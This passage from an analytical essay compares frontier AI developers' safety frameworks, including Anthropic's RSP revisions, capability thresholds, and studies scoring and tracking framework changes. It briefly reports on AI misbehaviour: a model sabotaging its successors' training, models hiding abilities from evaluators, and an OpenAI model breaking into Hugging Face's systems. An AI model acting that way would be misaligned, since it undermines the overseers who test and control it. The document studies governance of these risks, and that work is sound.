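Karnofsky explained the underlying logic in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In his main example, the "tripwire" is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggested a chance above 10 per cent for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A developer could deploy such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get the advice, and store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that could not meet both conditions should not even keep the model.

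A commitment like this gives test designers something definite to test for and security teams a deadline. But it is hard to find out whether a model has reached the tripwire. In the ideal experiment, people without expertise would try to build and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody can run such an experiment. Researchers can substitute harmless laboratory tasks, but these are slow and expensive. Most testers therefore used easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology.

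A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may be far from it too, because giving good answers is easier than guiding someone through the work. Karnofsky's remedy was a buffer, so that safeguards would apply when tests suggested that the tripwire was near. A cautious developer can follow that rule, but doing so doesn't produce evidence that would persuade a sceptical rival or government.

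In the Carnegie Endowment primer's rough timetable, more institutions would publish commitments over the next one to two years, formal standards and outside audits would then become more important, and regulation might be possible after about two years. Karnofsky warned against expecting voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the intellectual content of its proposal, had similar hopes. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) guessed that a very good policy could cut the risk about tenfold if developers implemented it effectively. He still thought it reasonable to object that a company causing a 1 per cent risk of extinction was not "responsible", and he doubted that the name was right. He said he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he believed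 they made regulation harder.

Hubinger imagined that governments would see the companies' policies working and turn them into binding regulation. Developers would eventually have to show that they understood a powerful model well enough to rule out deception, or stop scaling until they could. He was optimistic partly because the strictest conditions applied only to future models, and companies give up possible future profits more readily than present ones. The same reasoning suggests that companies would find their commitments harder to keep once those models arrived.

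### The objection in 2023

Akash Wasil replied to Hubinger that the debate suffered from "motte-and-bailey dynamics", in which people retreat to an easily defended claim when challenged and then use its credibility to promote one that is harder to defend. Here the easily defended claim was that a good RSP would be valuable, and the harder one was that the existing policy was good.

Wasil's ideal policy would name its tests, give the scores at which scaling must stop and specify the safeguards that would follow. It would also give evidence that the tests would be ready in time and would work, and address competitors who refused to take part. In Anthropic's policy he found mostly promises to work these things out later, especially for the most dangerous models. He did not blame Anthropic or METR for failing to solve a hard problem, but he objected that policymakers would come away with too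 favourable an impression. He thought they should have been told that the authors did not know how to do this and would strongly prefer government intervention.

The authors' texts support part of this charge. Hubinger wanted policies to include an "explicitly empty hole" for future tests of a powerful model's intentions, because nobody yet knew how to make such tests. That was candid, but it let a company adopt a policy whose most important part was missing. The authors have a better defence on regulation, because Hubinger's plan depended on it and both Christiano and Karnofsky wrote in October that voluntary policies were not enough. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky said that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. He preferred RSPs as a compromise because he thought many more people would agree to a conditional pause.

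Someone who reviewed Hubinger's post at the start of 2025 thought the plan already looked worse. The reviewer noted that Anthropic had still not set out requirements for ASL-4, and saw no likely way for most companies to have a reasonable policy in the time available.

### The plan as its authors described it in 2026

When Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February 2026, it published what it called a rough description of its original "theory of change", the ways it had hoped the policy would influence the world. Karnofsky listed three goals in his own account the same day. The two lists overlap, and most of the items have some counterpart in Callon's four steps.

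| Anthropic's aim | Karnofsky's nearest goal | Nearest step in Callon |
|---|---|---|
| An internal forcing function: staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching and training models | Make developers work on safeguards with urgency and focus | None |
| A race to the top: rivals adopt similar policies, which become industry standards or inform laws | Try out practices that regulators could later require | Enrolment of rivals and legislators |
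| Consensus about risks: when a model crosses a threshold, the evidence persuades others to act | Build shared knowledge of risks and safeguards | Speaking for the other groups |
| Later coordination with governments on safeguards that no company can achieve alone | No separate goal | Enrolment of governments |

Neither list includes Callon's first step, defining the problem, because METR had already done this in 2023 by turning the question of whether AI development should continue into one that could be answered with capability tests. The lists also omit *interessement*, the work of holding allies in place, but the 2023 texts contain devices for it. The conditional promise gave people with opposite fears a reason to support the same policy, and the escape clause made it less risky for a company to sign.

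Callon's theory fits the first frameworks poorly in three ways. Callon's researchers wanted to change what fishermen and scallops did, whereas Anthropic's first aim was to change its own conduct. The theory does little to explain an organisation that writes a document to discipline itself. The researchers also wanted everyone to keep going through their research programme, but METR and Anthropic hoped that governments would eventually take over. Finally, METR planned for defection from the start, unlike Callon's researchers.

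Star and Griesemer's concept of boundary objects describes the early stage better, since supporters could cooperate without agreeing about the danger. The people who wrote the frameworks hoped that test results would later turn this cooperation into agreement.

Both 2026 lists are recollections, and they differ slightly from the earlier texts. Karnofsky now says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. In *We're Not Ready* he called wide agreement that a pause would be right under certain conditions "an extremely valuable thing to establish". The statements are compatible, since in 2023 he expected regulation to enforce a pause. But in his 2026 list he names consensus on risks and safeguards, whereas in the earlier post he stressed consensus on pausing. Christiano had also counted a higher chance of a pause among the benefits. The 2026 account may accurately describe Karnofsky's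 own thinking without representing the views of everyone who promoted the idea.

### Version 3.0

Amodei and Anthropic's board unanimously approved version 3.0 of the company's policy, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of a *TIME* report. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. GovAI found that the company had removed this language and the promise to pause that it implied.

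Anthropic made several other cuts. It stopped specifying safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities, and it made protecting model weights from state-backed thieves a recommendation for the whole industry. It replaced two thresholds for automated AI research with one, and dropped its promise to write an "affirmative case" at the lower threshold explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyber operations from the framework without explaining why. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may now think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If so, OpenAI disagreed about hacking, and paused some of its work on Astra because of that risk six months later.

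Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. It also promised Risk Reports every three to six months to assess overall risk and explain why the company decided to proceed. The reports cover unreleased models that Anthropic judges could add significant risk. A new category, high-stakes sabotage, covers a model that uses its access to sensitive systems to manipulate how its successors are trained or deployed. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's more effective safeguards where the cost was comparable.

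GovAI explains that Anthropic's policy used to start from strict future safeguards, which the company could relax if competitors did not adopt similar ones. The policy now starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

The company justified this by describing a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, Anthropic said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The more responsible developer would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This argument assumes that rivals would not respond to a pause by slowing down, and that Anthropic does more good by staying near the front than harm by adding to the race. Karnofsky defends the first assumption by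 saying that some companies close behind would see a pause as an opportunity, though he doesn't name them.

METR had already discussed the same problem in 2023. Anthropic said the policy had to change in 2026 because of three developments: ambiguous evidence about risk, a political climate hostile to regulation, and higher-level safeguards that it could not achieve alone. For example, RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Karnofsky, with a somewhat different emphasis, said that the poor prospects for regulation were already known and that the change was mainly meant to correct design flaws.

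Anthropic's three reasons for the revision do not include commercial pressure. A week before the change, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei had admitted the company struggled to balance safety with profits. His admission does not show that profit drove the revision, but the official list may be incomplete.

#### The "zone of ambiguity"

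Biology is Anthropic's main example of ambiguous evidence. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the tests were too easy to show that the risk was high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

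Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the danger was real. He concluded that he had been wrong to imagine a single threshold that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious harm but late enough to convince the world. This was the weakness in the easy tests that he had described in 2024, and it undermined the part of the plan that relied on evidence to persuade others.

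#### Anthropic's verdict on its own plan

Anthropic judged that the internal forcing function had worked, because it had built better classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky supports this with details that an outsider could not easily have known. He says that making the models hard to misuse required work from many teams with different priorities, and that a published goal helped to coordinate them. He is also unsure whether the result was worth all the effort, which makes his testimony more believable than praise alone.

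Anthropic also claims success in the race to the top, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months but Google DeepMind took eight, and it published just before the Seoul summit, so government pressure is another possible cause. Anthropic says its policy helped inform later laws too. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the attempt to get if-then commitments into regulation ultimately failed, partly because what other companies adopted had limited substance. Both accounts can be right if rivals and legislators adopted the published framework but not the obligation to stop.

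By Anthropic's account, the plan mostly failed to create consensus about risks, and government action was slower than it had hoped.

### Whether Anthropic defected

Anthropic is a poor match for Callon's fishermen, who had never agreed to the plan they wrecked. Anthropic wrote its own promise and helped design the plan that others were supposed to join. It has also stayed involved, since it still publishes a framework and wants other companies to follow the new version.

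In February 2026, Anthropic was closer to the position of the three researchers after their collectors came up empty. The researchers' authority depended on larvae anchoring, just as Anthropic's case for wider action depended on tests clearly showing danger. When they didn't get that evidence, both changed their methods and tried again to persuade everyone else.

But Anthropic had also made a bargain with people who feared AI development. They could tolerate its work at the frontier because it had promised to stop under certain conditions. To them, the new policy looks like a defection, and the escape clause in version 2 does not fully excuse it. That clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that the company is now willing to cross such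 a threshold first. Anthropic also did not follow METR's recommendation to declare that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky said he did not think the catastrophic risk from current systems was high.

Callon's term therefore applies to Anthropic's bargain with these supporters, but not to its place among the companies that use frameworks. Callon's theory has no obvious way to describe an actor that breaks one relationship while strengthening others, perhaps because the researchers he studied had not promised anyone they would stop.

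### The charge of broken promises

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic benefited from people who believed the promise. In 2023 Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear", citing a passage in which Anthropic committed to pause whenever its scaling outstripped its safety procedures. Oliver Habryka, another critic, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh accuses Anthropic and its staff of using the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict regulation.

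Habryka's conversations were private, so we have only his word for them. Thomas's reply is stronger evidence because it goes against his employer's interest. He says one of the quotations was taken out of context and that the policy was meant to make regulation more likely. But he accepts that the company's early text and many of its employees gave a much firmer impression than the new policy supports. He calls this poor judgement, including on his own part.

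The critics generally do not think Anthropic should have kept the old policy. Habryka thinks the policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should still be held accountable. The post praises Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to act on it. The dispute is mostly about what Anthropic owes the people who relied on its word, and whether anyone should trust its next commitment.

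Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it could not change its commitments, but says the policy always allowed revision. He argues that a commitment made years in advance can force a company into actions that do little for safety. He also says the old policy distorted the company's judgement. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down at great cost, so there was enormous pressure to conclude that the model had not crossed it. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

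This is an important admission from someone inside the process, though it also supports the change he wanted. It can equally support letting someone other than the developer decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky considers external review promising but experimental, and he worries about finding reviewers who are both competent and free of ties to Anthropic.

Karnofsky had observed that legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do, and his critics also use this against him. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that a company that commits itself to less therefore gives legislators less to require. Karnofsky answers that companies can achieve more by adopting many practical measures than by promising a pause that none of them would carry out.

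Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's commentary, had a negative first impression of the change but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it was better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. They valued the Risk Reports most for covering internal models and explaining decisions. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open.

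Williams and Freund also noted that the new system relied on Anthropic to set its own goals and judge its own progress. Version 3.0 required outside review only if a model was extremely capable and the company had significantly redacted the report. They suggested firmer promises that would burden the company little, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before the release of the most capable models. They also argued that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it really believed that only collective action could solve the problem.

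Anthropic's early changes give some idea of how the new approach works. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met its goal of launching ambitious security research projects and had replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects. Launching a project is an easy goal to meet, so the later goals will be a better test. Version 3.2, published the same month, addressed part of GovAI's objection by letting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review and approve the choice of reviewers.

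*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* predicted that Anthropic would not stop, and its author promised to admit the mistake publicly if the company ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. If the pause in general releases that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 lasts and proves costly, it will support Karnofsky's view that a company can act with restraint without binding itself in advance. It would do less to restore confidence in written commitments, because Anthropic had already removed the one that might have required it to pause.

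## What the frameworks have in common when their texts are compared

Anthropic counts the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a success for its own policy because they are broadly similar to it. The headings are much alike, but the provisions under them differ enough that the same model could halt development at one company and change little at another.

### Shared headings

For its catalogue of December 2025, METR recorded which of nine common elements each of the twelve frameworks contained.

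| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| A procedure for updates | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
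| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Six companies' frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's contains four. Together, the frameworks contain 89 of a possible 108 elements, or 82 per cent. Every company promises some safeguards and some oversight, but a third state no conditions under which they would stop developing a model. These counts predate Anthropic's rewrite of its framework in February 2026.

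The companies also disagree about which dangers belong in a framework. Most frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and six companies name the automation of AI research. Meta and G42 cover only weapons and cyberattacks. Cohere lists malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, so its framework overlaps little with Anthropic's. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation, but OpenAI deals with persuasion elsewhere because it reserves its framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

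Companies that track the same danger may measure it differently. METR found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the other companies. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds and argues that they are more flexible while the science is still developing.

### Scores on 65 criteria

A framework can contain an element and still commit the company to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to measure how much each of the twelve frameworks commits its company to doing. The study comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers' risk management. It assesses the frameworks against a scheme that Siméon Campos, a co-author, and others had drawn up from practice in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking.

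The researchers turned this scheme into 65 weighted criteria in four groups: risk identification (how a company finds dangers), risk analysis (how much danger it will accept and how it measures danger), risk treatment (its safeguards) and risk governance (who decides and who checks). They scored twelve frameworks on every criterion and published all 780 scores, each with the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disputes a score can see where it disagrees.

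Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The study dates from 2025, so it can cover nothing later than version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that received the top score.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 per cent, which is the score a single framework would get if it matched the highest score any company had achieved on each criterion.

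| | Has a risk officer | Sets measurable thresholds | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Company B | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Peer ceiling | 80% | 60% | 70% |

Neither company scores close to 70 per cent, although one or the other has already published each half of what that score requires. If Company B had copied Company A's framework word for word, both would score 45 per cent and the ceiling would also be 45 per cent.

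The median score is 36 points below the ceiling. Anthropic, the leader, scored 16 points above the median, which shows that some companies promise more than others. The remaining 20 points exist only because other companies outscored Anthropic on particular criteria. Those companies wrote provisions that Anthropic lacked, which counts against simple imitation as the explanation for the frameworks' similarity. It also means that the frameworks had converged much more in their headings than in their commitments.

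The ceiling is probably a little too high, because scoring takes judgement and picking the best of twelve scores on every criterion also picks up the scorers' most generous mistakes. It is also uncertain whether one company could adopt all the best provisions together.

The gap between the ceiling and the median was widest in governance, at 75 per cent against 20. In risk analysis, the ceiling was only 39 per cent and the median 17. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk still need development. Few companies had borrowed such practices, however. Only Anthropic, which scored 75 per cent, described an executive risk officer in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a similar role, and the median score for this criterion was zero. Seven companies scored zero on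 internal audit.

DiMaggio and Powell's theory suggests that a visible feature such as a risk officer would spread early, because it makes a company look responsible. The role may have spread slowly because an officer with real power over releases also limits the chief executive.

The companies were most alike in what they left out. None reached 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance, which is the greatest risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers outside their fixed lists. They typically offered research directions instead of safeguards against loss of control over a model.

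The theory of boundary objects predicted vagueness on this point, but there are also simpler explanations. Nobody can yet calculate such a number with confidence, and if a company published one, critics could use it against the company.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five frameworks with international standards such as ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, and reaches a similar result. These standards treat risk as a combination of how severe a harm is and how likely it is. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, and the frameworks often don't state explicitly how that translates into severity and likelihood, or why the threshold is set where it is. The memo's support is only partly independent, because several of the people who wrote it, including Campos, also work at SaferAI.

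Ziosi and colleagues also found that some frameworks provide for outside stress tests, which risk-management standards rarely feature, and for reporting serious incidents, which the general standards do not explicitly address.

### One threshold in three frameworks

Similar provisions can differ widely between frameworks, as the thresholds for automating AI research show. Developers watch for this ability because a model that speeds up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner, perhaps before anyone can build safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has one such threshold, and version 2 of OpenAI's framework has two.

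| Threshold | A model reaches it if | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automation | Plans include full logs of critical development work, ambitious security projects and outside review of its Risk Reports |
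| OpenAI, High | Its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very able mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Requires its High standard of security |
| OpenAI, Critical | It is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months | Halts further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

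A model that doubled the pace of AI progress, with automation the likely cause, would cross Anthropic's threshold if the trend pointed to still faster progress. Under OpenAI's framework, it would reach High at most unless it was judged a superhuman researcher, because Critical otherwise requires a fivefold speedup. The gap between twofold and fivefold is large because progress compounds. In Anthropic's worked example, doubling the pace turns a ninefold yearly gain into an 81-fold one. At five times the pace, the gain would be about 59,000-fold (nine to the fifth power). OpenAI measures progress in generations of models, so the comparison is inexact, but a great deal of progress could occur between the two thresholds.

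A model could also meet OpenAI's definition of Critical without crossing Anthropic's threshold. For example, it might do research better than any human scientist but cost ten times as much as the people it would replace. OpenAI's definition has no limit on cost, so the model would meet it and development would have to stop. The model would fail Anthropic's replacement test because of its price, so it would cross Anthropic's threshold only if Anthropic also saw or expected a doubling of progress.

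Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's High level could give different results if AI tools made researchers far more productive but something else, such as a chip shortage, kept the overall pace of progress the same. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that this would not meet its threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace gives no strong reason to expect that. OpenAI's High level depends on how much AI helps researchers compared with 2024, so the same tools could meet it.

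According to METR's catalogue, Google DeepMind first identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets each "Critical Capability Level" at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one. It has a separate set of levels for machine learning research. The general method doesn't specify a pace of progress or a number of staff, so a model could reach Google DeepMind's level before or after either of the others.

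These differences already make company announcements hard to compare. A week after Anthropic told investors that its "dramatic acceleration" test was met, OpenAI rated its new model GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and the companion model GPT-6.2 Sol lower, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). These announcements do not show that Anthropic's models were further along, because Anthropic was relying on expected progress, while OpenAI's High level concerns the help a model gives now. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes evaluations for the Critical level in biology and cybersecurity, but only evaluations for High and some "additional informational assessments" in self-improvement.

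The threshold is hard to apply even within one company. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. By July it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* raises a similar objection to OpenAI's Critical level, arguing that models already outperform people at some narrow tasks, so OpenAI needs to explain what more a "superhuman research-scientist" would have to do.

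### Whether the threshold is a boundary object

Star's three conditions for a boundary object were different readings, joint work, and movement between a loose shared version and precise local ones.

The frameworks easily meet the condition about different readings, since people disagree about even a single threshold. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that one expert thought OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking might require a more severe kind of flaw. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if this incident did not meet the threshold, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. But Star thought this condition alone proved little.

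The frameworks show much less sign of joint work. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. These footnotes are good evidence that the companies read one another's frameworks, but not that they work together. Each company applies its own threshold for AI research to its own models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needs the other's reading to make a decision, in the way that Grinnell needed his collectors' labels.

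The developers share the phrase "automated AI research", but each has a different and somewhat unsettled definition of it. Anthropic clarified its definition in April 2026 after readers pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean doubling researchers' productivity, but the company admits that its definition is still not very precise. The phrase is therefore weaker than a boundary object, because a boundary object lets groups move between a loose shared version and precise versions of their own.

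The relationship between a developer and its regulators fits the concept better. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's compliance document, has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. It builds on the Preparedness Framework, which does not track manipulation. OpenAI thus keeps two linked versions for two groups with different purposes. The texts alone cannot show whether its staff and the regulators work back and forth between them.

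### Clauses about rivals

Some provisions link the frameworks by making one company's duties depend on what other companies do. Under its "marginal risk" clause, OpenAI may lower its safeguards in an area if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a model with High or Critical abilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, with information to support that claim.

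The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50. The clause would not let OpenAI go as low as 50. But the condition about overall risk gives the least protection when it matters most, because a laxer rival makes it easier for OpenAI to argue that attackers would use the rival's model anyway and that lowering its own safeguards would change little.

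When OpenAI added the clause, Fortune (2025) pointed out that it covers even "critical risk" models and reported that safety experts were divided over the framework's changes. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also takes rivals into account outside the clause, by considering the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient.

Anthropic's version mostly works in the other direction, with stricter duties when rivals behave well. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race where at least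 one competitor is careless, though it says it would strongly consider pausing even then. This case looks the most probable. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic has set some conditions on using a rival's conduct as an excuse. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to existing risk, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic uses the argument at all while industry-wide risk is high, it must publish how its models compare with competitors' and what it did to encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

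Rivals can affect a framework less visibly, through the baseline it uses to measure how much danger a model adds. For example, an attacker might have a 1 per cent chance of success without AI and a 5 per cent chance with one company's model. If a second company then releases an equally helpful model, that model adds 4 percentage points when the baseline is a world without AI, but nothing when the baseline includes the first company's model.

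Several developers have avoided this problem by fixing the baseline in the past. For High biological capability, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's biological threshold uses a baseline without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to the best models of 2023. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If that comparison includes rivals' current models, each dangerous release makes it easier for the next model to stay below the threshold.

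Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could weaken their standards together if they measure risk against one another. Even a developer without a framework can trigger this. In Callon's terms, OpenAI has written its competitors into its framework without asking them to accept a role. Differences between thresholds also make OpenAI's clause hard to use honestly, because OpenAI must confirm that a rival's model has reached High or Critical by OpenAI's definition, while the rival has probably tested the model against its own.

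### Text, practice and the yardstick

A company can fall short of its written policy in ways that scoring the text would not reveal. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

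A company's conduct can also be better than its written framework. In August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored. OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond its Preparedness Framework, so a score for that document would leave out much of this work.

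Stelling and colleagues caution that they scored whether commitments were present, without judging their quality, and that the scoring was partly subjective. They also acknowledge that documents may not reflect practice. A company could raise its score by describing a risk officer's role well, even if it then ignored that officer, much as members of the chemical industry's programme could adopt its codes without reducing their emissions.

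Nuclear power, aviation and finance are also debatable models for AI. Airlines and regulators made flying safer over decades, partly by investigating crashes, and they have enough flights to estimate how often accidents happen. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and if the first one is irreversible, they won't be able to learn from it. A risk tolerance stated as a probability could therefore be more precise than the evidence supports. An AI system might also conceal a dangerous ability from its evaluators, a problem that doesn't arise when testing aircraft parts. Stelling and colleagues raise several of these differences, but conclude that AI developers need to do more in advance than older industries did.

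Ziosi and colleagues add that the existing standards for AI risk predate general-purpose models and are often too abstract to apply to them. A medical device has an intended use, so its maker can organise a risk assessment around that use, but a general-purpose model has countless uses. ISO reviews its standards every five years, whereas Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in the first seven months of 2026.

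These objections are strongest against the criteria for risk analysis, where even the peer ceiling was only 39 per cent. A low mark there may reflect the state of the science more than a company's lack of effort. The objections do little to excuse the marks for governance, because a company can appoint a risk officer or give its internal auditors a role without any new science. By 2025, most of the twelve had not committed in writing to either.

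## How the frameworks change from one version to the next

Scores like those from Stelling and colleagues describe a framework at one moment. The company can loosen the text a month later, and someone who reads only the new version will not know what was removed. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how much of this change companies disclose. Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks, 43 files in total, with nine related documents and whatever each company had published about each revision.

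Seven of the companies had issued at least two labelled versions, which gives nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs commitment by commitment. For five of the other seven, Anthropic had published a redline, a copy of the text that marks every deletion and insertion.

### How Zhu counted changes

Zhu defined a commitment as any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, whether firmly ("must") or loosely ("may"). For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one, then searched the newer version for commitments that had no predecessor. This produced 710 commitments, each with one of six outcomes. Suppose a company had promised to test its models every three months:

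| Outcome | What happens to the promise |
|---|---|
| Retained | The company rewords it but still promises a test every three months |
| Strengthened | The company now promises a test every month |
| Weakened | The company promises a test every six months, or only "aims" to test every three |
| Removed | The promise disappears |
| Relocated | The promise survives only in a separate document or among non-binding recommendations |
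| Added | The promise is new, with no counterpart in the older version |

A change is material if it alters the scope of the commitment, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how strongly the company binds itself, what it discloses, or what follows from a result. New wording with the same force does not count. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

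Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Meta passed this test when it relaxed its rule for high-risk models, because its changelog lists the move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft passed only partly when it decided to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six, because it told readers that it was "adjusting the update cadence" without saying whether updates would be more or less frequent. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". Version 2 has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions the difference, so Zhu classed this change as silent.

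### The silent revision rate

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a company's account does not identify. The strict version treats a partly announced change as silent, and the lenient version does not:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its framework when it moved from version 2.2 to version 3.0 in February 2026. It announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and left 27 unmentioned. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is 58/86, or 0.67. The lenient rate, which counts only the unmentioned ones, is 27/86, or 0.31.

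Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was the longest in the study, at more than 14,000 words, and explained in detail why the company had given up its promise to pause. But it did not mention that Anthropic would no longer keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that the company had moved its commitments on security audits to a compliance document.

Zhu's standard for "announced" is also fairly generous. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to delete model weights in some circumstances, but version 3.0 does not include that promise. Zhu counted the removal as announced because Anthropic had said it was replacing its hardest unilateral commitments as a class, though a reader would not have learned that deletion was among them.

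| Revision | Form of the company's account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Existing commitments: share of material changes that weakened them |
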